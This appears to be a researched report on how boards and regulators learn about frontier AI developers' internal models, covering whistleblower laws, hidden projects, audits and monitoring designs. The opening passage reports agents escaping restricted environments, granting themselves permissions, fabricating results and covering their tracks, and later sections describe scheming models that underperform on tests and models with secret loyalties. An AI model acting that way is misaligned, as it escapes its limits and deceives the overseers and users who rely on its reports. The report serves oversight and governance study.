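METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. METR had access to the models, their raw "chains of thought" (the working notes a model writes as it reasons) and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored their agents. It also drew on its own tests, public documents and an exercise in which an embedded team probed Anthropic's defenses. It wrote a private report for each company before publishing the joint one.

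The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The agents broke out of restricted environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. In a June progress report, METR (2026) charted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. The deception scale is especially relevant to overseers because staff can report an agent that openly exceeds its permissions, but a test result it invents may end up in the board's papers.

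The total of 44 doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it is not a share of the tasks they performed. A company that monitors its agents closely may also find more incidents than one that doesn't. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so a director can't use the public report to find out whether their company is doing worse than its rivals.

The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments. It acknowledges that the companies' redactions removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text, but says it stands by its conclusions.

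After the July breach, METR called for companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review the most serious investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants these investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR admits that a full investigation could take months, so a board would also need a quick first account of what happened.

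Few directors get access like METR's under the frameworks. That access shows that developers can share unreleased models and raw reasoning with outsiders when they want to, which makes it harder for them to argue that security prevents them from showing the same material to a director. It doesn't show what directors received, because METR studied the agents and the companies' arguments about them, not board papers. METR sent its private reports to the companies, which may or may not have passed them on to their directors.

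Anthropic's policy provides a more direct check by requiring the company to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could compare the date of each decision with the date the board and the trustees learned of it, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish their findings. A director of a Delaware company can ask for METR's private report by name, without waiting for that review or knowing which projects the report describes.

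## Staff warnings and the laws that bring them to the board, 2024 to 2026

Directors can ask for a specific document only if they know it exists, and they often learn that from an employee. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to pass some staff warnings on to their directors. The law followed a 2024 dispute over what former OpenAI employees were allowed to say.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

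In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose his.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and should have. Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity, though a signature doesn't prove he had noticed that provision. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promise.

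The agreements could also keep information from the board. Former employees are some of the best witnesses a director can find because the company can no longer fire them, but OpenAI's agreements gave them a new reason to keep quiet. According to The Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July that OpenAI had also required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities.

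### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen were anonymous. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for ‘right to warn’* notes that OpenAI had announced its Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, had recently left the company.

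The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. Their confidentiality agreements let them raise these concerns only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. The letter did not describe any particular hidden project, so it is evidence of the restrictions on staff and not of a specific danger. It asked companies to make four promises:

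- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money people have earned
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

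The anonymous route would help directors most, because warnings would reach them without passing through a manager. The promise about confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed, and nobody can take back a published security detail. The signers partly accepted this objection and agreed that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process if the company has one.

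### What the companies changed

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, which its new board announced in March 2024, and it published its policy on raising concerns later that year. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its past agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In October it added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise that such clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed.

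These changes made it safer for staff to raise concerns. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and the board learns of a hotline report only if whoever receives it passes it on.

### California's channel to the board

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

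SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies as a covered employee. An engineer who keeps the training computers running probably doesn't, although that engineer may be the first to notice a training run that nobody has mentioned.

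SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's safety rules. The company must then update the employee monthly on its investigation and the actions it has taken.

At least once each quarter, the company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. This exception is sensible, but it doesn't forbid the company to tell the accused or prevent the accused person's subordinates from running the investigation.

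SB 53 also bans retaliation, and any contract that stops a covered employee from taking a warning to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. For these protections, the employee needs "reasonable cause", a higher standard than good faith. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

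That list does not name directors. A director might count as "a person with authority over" the employee, but a single director usually can't give staff orders, and one of Anthropic's trustees has an even weaker claim. The list also omits journalists, so SB 53 may not stop a company from banning public criticism in its exit agreements, as long as staff can still go to the listed people. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees not covered by SB 53 when they report lawbreaking.

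The rules on internal models mostly benefit the state. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

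SB 53 does not require the company to send these summaries to its directors, so a state official could know more about an internal model than the board does. Directors can fix this by requesting the summaries, which are company records.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, misses an incident report or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention the staff channel or the quarterly reports to directors. An employee may be able to sue over either, but wouldn't necessarily know whether the directors had received any reports. A company could bring the quarterly reports under the penalty clause by writing them into its framework.

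### One engineer's report

Suppose an engineer who tests models for hacking ability finds that a research team has been using a new model for weeks without a risk assessment. The company shares its staff reports with the directors on the morning of 1 July, and the engineer files an anonymous report that afternoon.

The engineer's job makes them a covered employee. Whether the company has broken the law is less clear, because SB 53 doesn't directly require an assessment of every internal model. The company is in breach if its framework promised one, which may depend on whether a few weeks of use by one team is "extensive", a word the law doesn't define. The engineer doesn't have to settle this before reporting, because the law only requires good faith.

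| Date | What the company must do | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Accept the report | Whoever runs the channel |
| About 1 August | Send the first monthly update | The engineer |
| September to December | Send four more updates | The engineer |
| 31 December | Share the report and its response | Officers and directors, except anyone accused |

The longest lawful delay is therefore 183 days, if "each quarter" means each calendar quarter. The company shared reports on 1 July, the first day of one quarter, and can wait until 31 December, the last day of the next, before sharing them again. A court might read the phrase as "every three months", which would make the deadline 1 October, 92 days later. But the legislature used "every three months" for the summaries that go to the state, so it may have meant something looser here.

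Most companies would presumably move faster, and an officer can call a director the same day.

The company may not have to report anything to the state in the meantime. It has to summarize only the assessments it has made, and nobody has assessed this model. It has to report to the state within 15 days only if a critical safety incident has happened. However, an engineer with reasonable cause can go to the Attorney General on 1 July, who could then know about the model six months before the board does. If the engineer weren't a covered employee, SB 53 would set no deadline for telling the directors.

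### New York leaves the channel out

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has much the same rules on frameworks and internal models as SB 53. RAISE is slightly stricter about summaries of internal risk, because a developer needs the state's agreement for any schedule other than every three months. But it contains no staff channel, no definition of a covered employee and no duty to report to directors.

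An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the Attorney General, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley attributes the removal of this section to the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it to an earlier round. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* confirms that the final law has no whistleblower protections. Staff keep whatever rights New York's other laws give them, but the RAISE Act gives directors no new way to hear from them.

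The amendments also dropped a yearly independent audit, which Illinois has since adopted.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act copies California's staff channel almost word for word, including the definition of a covered employee, the monthly updates, the quarterly reports and the exception for the accused. These rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The act also requires summaries of internal risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but it doesn't require developers to publish a framework until 1 January 2028.

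Illinois, like California, lists no penalty for failing to provide the channel, and its AI law gives employees no right to sue. But the state's general Whistleblower Act is better than SB 53 in one respect. It bans retaliation against an employee who tells a board member, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee doesn't have to work on safety or figure out whether the director counts as a superior.

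From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Directors could accept similar terms if management said a document was too sensitive to send them.

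The audit covers the part of the law on frameworks, public reports and internal use. The staff channel is in a different part, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether directors received their quarterly reports. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. An auditor who compared the framework with a list of internal models might find the unassessed model in the example even if no employee had reported it.

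Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law doesn't require the company to give directors the full version, so they should ask for it.

### Europe assigns the responsibility

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is mainly about who inside a company is responsible for risk. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, but they can also show this in other ways. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The rules behind the code took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin.

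A company that signs must define who oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk, which roughly means a danger from the most capable models that could affect society as a whole. The code presumes that a large company has done this properly if it takes these steps:

- A board committee or independent body oversees the risk.
- Executives in charge of research or products own it.
- A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors it.
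- Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the controls are adequate.

This is close to the Three Lines Model. It gives the board two sources of information besides the executives who build the models, although one of those sources is also an executive.

The code also requires the board to oversee whether everyone with these responsibilities has suitable resources, including "access to information and knowledge". A committee could cite this if management refused to show it a test result. But the clause doesn't specify which information the committee should get or how soon, so management could easily dispute the request.

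Companies that sign the code also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy. Another is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk that they learned through work for the company, which seems to include contractors. These are only examples, so a company could skip the survey without breaking the code.

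| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Voluntary; underlying rules from 2 August 2025 |
| Anonymous staff channel | For covered employees | None | For covered employees | Not a separate duty |
| What directors receive | Staff reports each quarter | Nothing specified | Staff reports each quarter | Assurance about risk controls, with no fixed interval |
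| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | As appropriate |

### How much can staff tell a board?

Sutskever's 2023 memo, which was largely unchecked and sent by disappearing email, is a good argument for a formal reporting channel. A channel like California's would have created a lasting record and required the company to investigate and report the result to every director except those the memo accused.

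But much of the memo would not have qualified, because a chief executive's dishonesty is not in itself a catastrophic risk. The claim about a skipped safety review might have qualified if the company's framework required the review. SB 53 therefore suits warnings about a particular model or a broken rule better than warnings that managers keep misleading people.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes SB 53 but credits it with recognizing that staff need a secure channel and must know their rights. Directors have a duty of oversight, so a written warning is hard for them to ignore.

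Staff can report only what they can see, though. If a company restricts a project to a few named people, only they can report on it, and anonymity offers them little protection when, say, only ten people knew about the model. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which might exclude some military work.

California and Illinois define a covered employee as an "employee", which may exclude contractors, even though outside testers sometimes see a model before the directors do. A separate Illinois House bill avoids this by counting contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks as employees. Former staff may also be unable to use the channel, although the Right to Warn letter asked for them to have access.

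Even a report that enters the channel may reach the board in a weaker form. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes what directors receive as "summaries", but the text of SB 53 calls for the disclosures and responses themselves. The person who writes a summary may work for the manager whose project is in question, and could easily turn "model in use without a risk assessment" into "query about documentation, now resolved". Directors should insist on the original wording, removing only details that would identify the employee.

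There is a reasonable case for quarterly reports, because managers need time to investigate, some complaints will be mistaken, and part-time directors can't deal with every one as it arrives. But a claim that nobody has assessed a model can be checked quickly by asking for the assessment. A board could ask to see such claims within a week and leave the rest for the quarterly meeting.

### The first year of reports

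Outsiders cannot easily judge how well California's channel worked in 2026. Staff reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General's first annual report on them is not due until 2027. It will contain only anonymized, combined information about the reports the Attorney General has reviewed. It will not cover warnings that stayed inside a company, which the quarterly rule is supposed to bring to directors. Directors could find out how well the channel worked at their own company by asking how many reports the company received and how long each one took to reach them.

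## Projects hidden from reviewers, and the designs meant to expose them, 2018 to 2026

Companies usually compartmentalize a project, restricting knowledge of it to a few named people, for security. Whatever the reason, this makes the project harder for reviewers to find or examine. Google compartmentalized a censored search engine for China, and OpenAI has done the same with unreleased models. These restrictions alone do not prove that either company meant to evade oversight.

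### Google's Dragonfly project

Dragonfly was a version of Google's search engine that would have followed China's censorship rules. Although it was not an AI model, the case is useful because people who worked on it, including its privacy reviewer, have described how executives limited scrutiny. Executives began discussing the plan in 2016, and the public learned of it only in August 2018. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, estimates that about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees worked on it.

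Google normally required its legal, privacy and security teams to review every new product. In January 2017 it assigned the privacy review of Dragonfly, its secret China project, to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years. Zunger and three anonymous colleagues told The Intercept (*Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, 2018) that Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, and other executives kept privacy and security staff out of key meetings and tried to sideline the review. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to check, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

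The six to eight reviewers wrote a report anyway. It ran to more than a dozen pages and concluded that China would expect Google to function as part of its policing and surveillance system. Zunger planned to discuss it with Google's senior leaders, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google repeatedly postponed the meeting, then held it in late June 2017 without telling Zunger or the security team. Zunger thought the exclusion was deliberate. He left for another job and does not know what became of the report.

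Two people said that leaders often discussed Dragonfly only aloud and took no notes at high-level meetings. Without notes, a director's right to inspect records would have been much less useful. Staff on the project were forbidden to discuss it with Pichai or with Sergey Brin, a co-founder and director, who later told employees that he had known nothing about it. Gallagher could not establish how much the other directors, apart from Pichai, knew.

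The privacy team had real power once it knew the facts. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying what people in China searched for on 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out which results the censors would block. Privacy staff should have reviewed this, but they first heard about it from the press. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that the privacy staff confronted the managers, and Google stopped the engineers from using the data. Two people familiar with the plans said this effectively ended work on the search engine.

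Google declined to answer questions for the account of the privacy review, and Beaumont did not respond. Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead Dragonfly, wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security". Pichai described the project as an experiment and told Congress that "right now" there were no plans to launch it. But Google's head of search had told staff in July 2018 that he hoped to launch it between January and April 2019.

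Some employees were not satisfied and looked for themselves. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that they had found work continuing on a batch of code associated with Dragonfly. A later Intercept report (2019) said Google had replied that there was "no work being undertaken on such a project" and that the team had moved on. The code changes may have had an innocent explanation, such as tidying up, but the employees could check management's statement against a record that management had not written for them.

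Google also had ordinary reasons for secrecy. Companies often guard new products, and this one needed approval from Chinese officials, so a leak could have spoiled the negotiations. Restricting it to 300 people is therefore weak evidence that executives wanted to avoid scrutiny. The missed meeting and Beaumont's reported remark are better evidence, though they come from one named critic and three anonymous colleagues.

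### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was developing projects under a system of "information tenting". Only people "read into" a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). One example was o1, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only staff with clearance for o1 could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

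OpenAI introduced fingerprint scanners, kept some technology on offline computers, and required approval before other systems could go online. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* adds that the company vetted staff more strictly.

The changes began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek has not commented. Tents would do little to stop distillation, because a rival can collect answers by using the finished product like any other customer. They protect much better against an insider who wants to copy an unreleased method.

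According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the measures were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident. That is plausible, since they began before DeepSeek's release. The press accounts describe slower work and frustrated colleagues, but they don't mention any safety reviewer or director who was refused access to a tented project. OpenAI may have given its reviewers access to every project.

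The design of the tents matters more for oversight than their existence. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". Under such a rule, a safety reviewer who needs only a model's test results must also receive its most valuable secrets, so a project manager has a defensible reason to refuse. OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed, which makes refusing harder to justify.

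### The case for secrecy

AI developers have valuable secrets that are easy to carry away. The US Justice Department has charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. McKay points out that a thief can use a stolen AI algorithm almost immediately, whereas a stolen chip design still needs a factory. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI's employees and obtained internal secrets. GZERO Media reports that the hacker was a private individual, and that employees worried a foreign government could do the same.

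Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the company cannot get them back and the thief can remove the model's safeguards. Schuett cites a report by the research organization RAND suggesting that developers could not defend themselves against the most capable attackers. OpenAI lists insider threats among the dangers its security has to address. Every additional person with access, including a safety reviewer, is someone a spy could bribe, threaten or trick.

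Restricting access can also make a dangerous model safer. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, recommends need-to-know access to the most capable internal systems. Under its proposal, access would narrow as models become more capable, and security would be tight enough that no employee could retrain a model on a large scale unobserved. Safety researchers who want developers to tell overseers more therefore often want them to restrict everyone else's access.

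Even the fact that a project exists can be valuable to a rival. A company that learns OpenAI is investing heavily in a new training method may try the same idea without needing the code. A spy who obtained a complete list of secret projects would also know where to look.

The risk of theft is a good reason to limit who sees the list of projects, but a poor reason to keep it from the overseers. A director can learn a project's code name, size, start date and responsible executive, as well as whether anyone has tested the model and how many employees use it. None of this would reveal how the model works or let a thief rebuild it. OpenAI appointed a retired general, Paul Nakasone, to its board partly to help oversee cybersecurity, and someone with his background can presumably keep a list of code names safe.

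Overseers who need more detail can get it in stages. Gomez and colleagues propose letting general auditors read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems, and reserving supervised clean rooms for technical specialists who examine weights and attack tests. They draw on precedents from competition law and the secure facilities that governments use for classified documents. OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a fixed period and capped how fast it could collect the material.

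Several designs would give overseers some of this knowledge.

| Design | What overseers learn | Main cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project register | Which projects exist, how big they are and who runs them | The list is a target for spies | No known commitment to show overseers a full register |
| Read access for safety staff | What the code, logs and test results contain | More people could leak secrets | Limited forms only |
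| Cleared overseer in each restricted project | What is going on inside it | One more insider per project | No known general rule |
| Internal audit | Whether controls and management's reports are reliable | Delay, and a shortage of skilled people | No clear example by the end of 2025 |
| Oversight board for internal deployment | What a model can do before staff use it | Slower internal launches | Some testing and monitoring, without the board |
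| Transparency about leaders' own use | What executives do with models and computing power | Executives lose privacy and some control | Not as a whole |

### A register of projects

A register would list every large training run and every internal deployment before the work begins. The closest equivalent in ordinary auditing is the "audit universe", which Gomez and colleagues describe as an inventory of every part of an organization that auditors might examine. Auditors normally build the year's plan from this inventory, so they will probably miss any project left off it.

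Other industries already have to declare unreleased products. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of a US manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical. The company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity it will make, the maximum number of people who will receive or be exposed to the chemical, and how long the test will last. A register of AI projects could work similarly. Each entry would list the most computing power the project may use, the most employees who may have access, and an end date. A team would have to update its entry before exceeding any of these limits, so a small experiment could not grow into a major project without the change being recorded.

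Keeping a register should take little extra work, because a developer already has to schedule its chips and decide which team gets them. OpenAI's actions in August 2026 suggest that it could produce at least part of one, since a company has to know where a certain kind of work is to pause all of it. Axios reports that the company paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment. It also kept many research workloads related to cybersecurity or its Astra model on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

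A register is most useful to people who don't know that a project exists. Google's other directors would have learned about Dragonfly from one, but it would not have got Zunger into the June 2017 meeting.

### Read access and cleared overseers

Safety staff with read access can open a project's records without asking its manager, and compare its entry in the register with its code, test results and the logs of who has used the model. If Google's privacy staff had been watching the logs for 265.com, they might have noticed the engineers' use of the data before a journalist did.

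Read access adds more potential leakers than any other design here. A developer can reduce the risk by excluding weights and the most sensitive code, preventing downloads and recording every search. It also has to decide who counts as safety staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes giving full access to selected people with security clearance, such as security researchers, and little or none to product and sales teams.

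Companies have adopted parts of this idea. Google's employees could evidently see enough code in 2019 to follow work on Dragonfly, and Anthropic promises to share its full Risk Report with some staff. But access to a finished report doesn't by itself let staff look through the records behind it.

If a project is too sensitive even for that, the company could clear at least one overseer who does not report to the project's managers and can go directly to a director. Clearing one more person adds little security risk, but one person is easy to ignore. Zunger knew a great deal about Dragonfly from the inside and still missed the key discussion.

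The overseer would be in a stronger position if the company needed their sign-off on the review before starting a large run or letting staff use a model. Managers would then have a reason to invite the overseer to meetings. The company should also appoint a deputy, because otherwise a project could stall when the overseer is ill or go unwatched when they leave.

### Checking the register against the computers

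A register depends on people entering their projects honestly. Training a large model uses a lot of computing power, so an auditor can compare the register with what the machines did. Suppose an invented developer measures its use in accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI, and one accelerator-hour is one of these chips assigned to the company for one hour, whether or not it is busy. The auditor finds these figures for one month:

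| Use | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Total on the meters | 1,000,000 |
| Registered projects | 940,000 |
| Idle time and maintenance | 35,000 |
| Unexplained | 25,000 |

Subtracting 940,000 and 35,000 from the total leaves the unexplained hours. They are only 2.5% of the total, but enough to run 512 accelerators for about 49 hours. Crashed jobs and poor record-keeping could account for all of them, so the auditor should ask about the gap but not treat it as proof of a secret project.

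Two days on 512 chips, or about 25,000 chip-hours, would not be enough to build a leading model from scratch. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that, the total is about 3.6 × 10²² operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶, more than 2,700 times higher. Two days might still be enough to retrain an existing model for a new purpose or remove some of its safeguards, which could matter just as much to a safety team.

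Small projects can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. A run on 64 accelerators for one day uses 1,536 accelerator-hours, or about 0.15% of the total, and the auditor could never finish investigating every discrepancy of that size. A project that mainly uses a finished model, without further training, may be even harder to notice.

Mislabeled projects are harder to catch because they leave no gap in the totals. If a team registers 40,000 hours as routine testing but spends them training a new model, those hours are already counted in the 940,000. The same is true of work wrongly recorded as maintenance. Auditors therefore need to pick some registered projects at random and check that the logs and the resulting models match the description. They should also check that the meters cover all the computing power the company pays for, including any it rents.

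A percentage limit that looks strict at a small company could allow a big one to hide a substantial project. A developer that used 100 million accelerator-hours a month and accepted the same 2.5% gap would leave 2.5 million hours unexplained, enough to run 512 accelerators for more than 200 days. Larger developers therefore need a limit in hours.

The people who run the projects should not also supply the total. Invoices from cloud companies and readings from the data centers would be better sources, and an internal auditor would be well suited to collect them.

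### Internal audit

Schuett proposes an internal audit function that reports to the board. Its auditors could run such checks, sit in on discussions of test results, and challenge researchers who play down bad ones. He worries that staff might follow a safety framework only superficially, since a pause would cost the company a great deal and they would want to conclude that the safeguards were good enough.

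Gomez and colleagues suggest tests that would be particularly good at exposing hidden work. An auditor can check whether the model in use is an exact copy of the one the safety team examined, search the history of the training code for undocumented changes, and look for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved objections.

Governance documents alone would not be enough to expose hidden projects. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had policies for handling security incidents before its 2017 data breach but had failed to fix known weaknesses.

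Auditing would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by more weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in a company's own interest, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument is fair for products but weaker for internal models, whose mistakes the public may never see.

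Auditors would also be hard to find, because few people know both auditing and AI. A developer could hire an outside firm, but would then have to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. This seems the best compromise, as long as the board, not the chief executive, decides whether the head of audit keeps the job.

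In December 2025, more than two years after Schuett's proposal, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that checks on developers covered the governance of the whole company as well as particular models and security certificates. Anthropic's yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own policy covers some of the same ground, but the reviewers are not a permanent department that can look into a project at any time.

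### A board for internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes two new bodies to control the internal use of highly capable models. Before other employees could use a model, an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test it, restrict what it could do and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether to allow internal use, and for whom. The tests would look especially for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model could hide other dangers by deliberately doing badly on tests.

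After approving a model, the overseeing board could review its usage every day, check who had permission to use it, and receive automatic alerts when someone broke the rules. The board would also make sure that employees who used the model got a document describing its abilities, including the dangerous ones. This would help people outside the safety team recognize when something had gone wrong.

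Stix and colleagues would prefer an overseeing board of independent outsiders or, for models that matter to national security, government officials. Independent members could say no more easily, but they would still depend on the internal team's report. If a research group never sent its model to the team, the board would not hear about it unless the monitoring detected it. The company might also be able to overrule or disband the board, a weakness that *AI Behind Closed Doors* acknowledges, citing OpenAI's experience in 2023.

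The main drawback is that researchers would have to wait for tests and a decision before using a new model. Developers compete partly by using their own models to build better ones, so even a short delay would matter to them. To limit the burden, the proposal would require extra safeguards only when a model's test results cross a threshold the company has set in advance.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent and cited evidence that companies were not monitoring their own use. That has changed somewhat. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI later said it had "universal monitoring" for risky actions and misalignment wherever Astra worked as an agent, including during training and evaluation, according to a news story on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.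 These measures cover important parts of the internal team's job, but management still decides whether to use the model, and the monitoring OpenAI described covers one model, not every project.

### When the leaders are the risk

Most of these designs assume that someone senior wants the truth. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a case where that may not be true, in which a small group, possibly including the leaders of an AI developer, uses advanced AI to seize power. Leaders who want to do something seriously wrong normally need many people to help them, and some of those people may refuse or warn others. If AI systems did the work instead, there might be almost nobody to object.

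Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about models with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve everyone but covertly work for one person or group. They recommend that independent groups examine models, training data and training code for signs of this. They also say developers should share information about what their models can do, how those models are supposed to behave and how the company uses its computing power. Security measures should apply to senior executives too, so that a chief executive cannot privately use a version of a model without safeguards.

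Checking how models are used would reveal misuse that an ordinary project register could miss, because a leader might misuse a known model without starting a new project. Executives would lose some privacy and control. The checks could also spread sensitive information about powerful models, although the people doing them would not usually need a copy of the weights.

No developer is known to have adopted the whole proposal. Monitoring like OpenAI's could help if it recorded what executives asked a model to do, but it would be of little use if those executives could switch it off or delete the results. A director or auditor outside their control would need to hold a copy of the logs. The project register needs the same protection, because a chief executive who can remove an entry before the board reads it can still hide a project.

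## The information rights in OpenAI's agreements with two states, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's directors could not count on hearing about a launch, even though they had the power to dismiss the chief executive. In October 2025 California and Delaware obtained written terms that partly address this problem. The terms entitle one director, Zico Kolter, to see much of what the board of OpenAI's business sees. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of a model.

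### From a new committee to a deal with two states

OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024. The committee was not independent of management at first, because its members included Altman, the chief executive, whose work it helped oversee. OpenAI listed him as a member when Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined later that year. Altman left in September. On 15 September the nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a written resolution.

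Three months later the company proposed a restructuring that would have left the committee with little to oversee. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's powers over the business and would have run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

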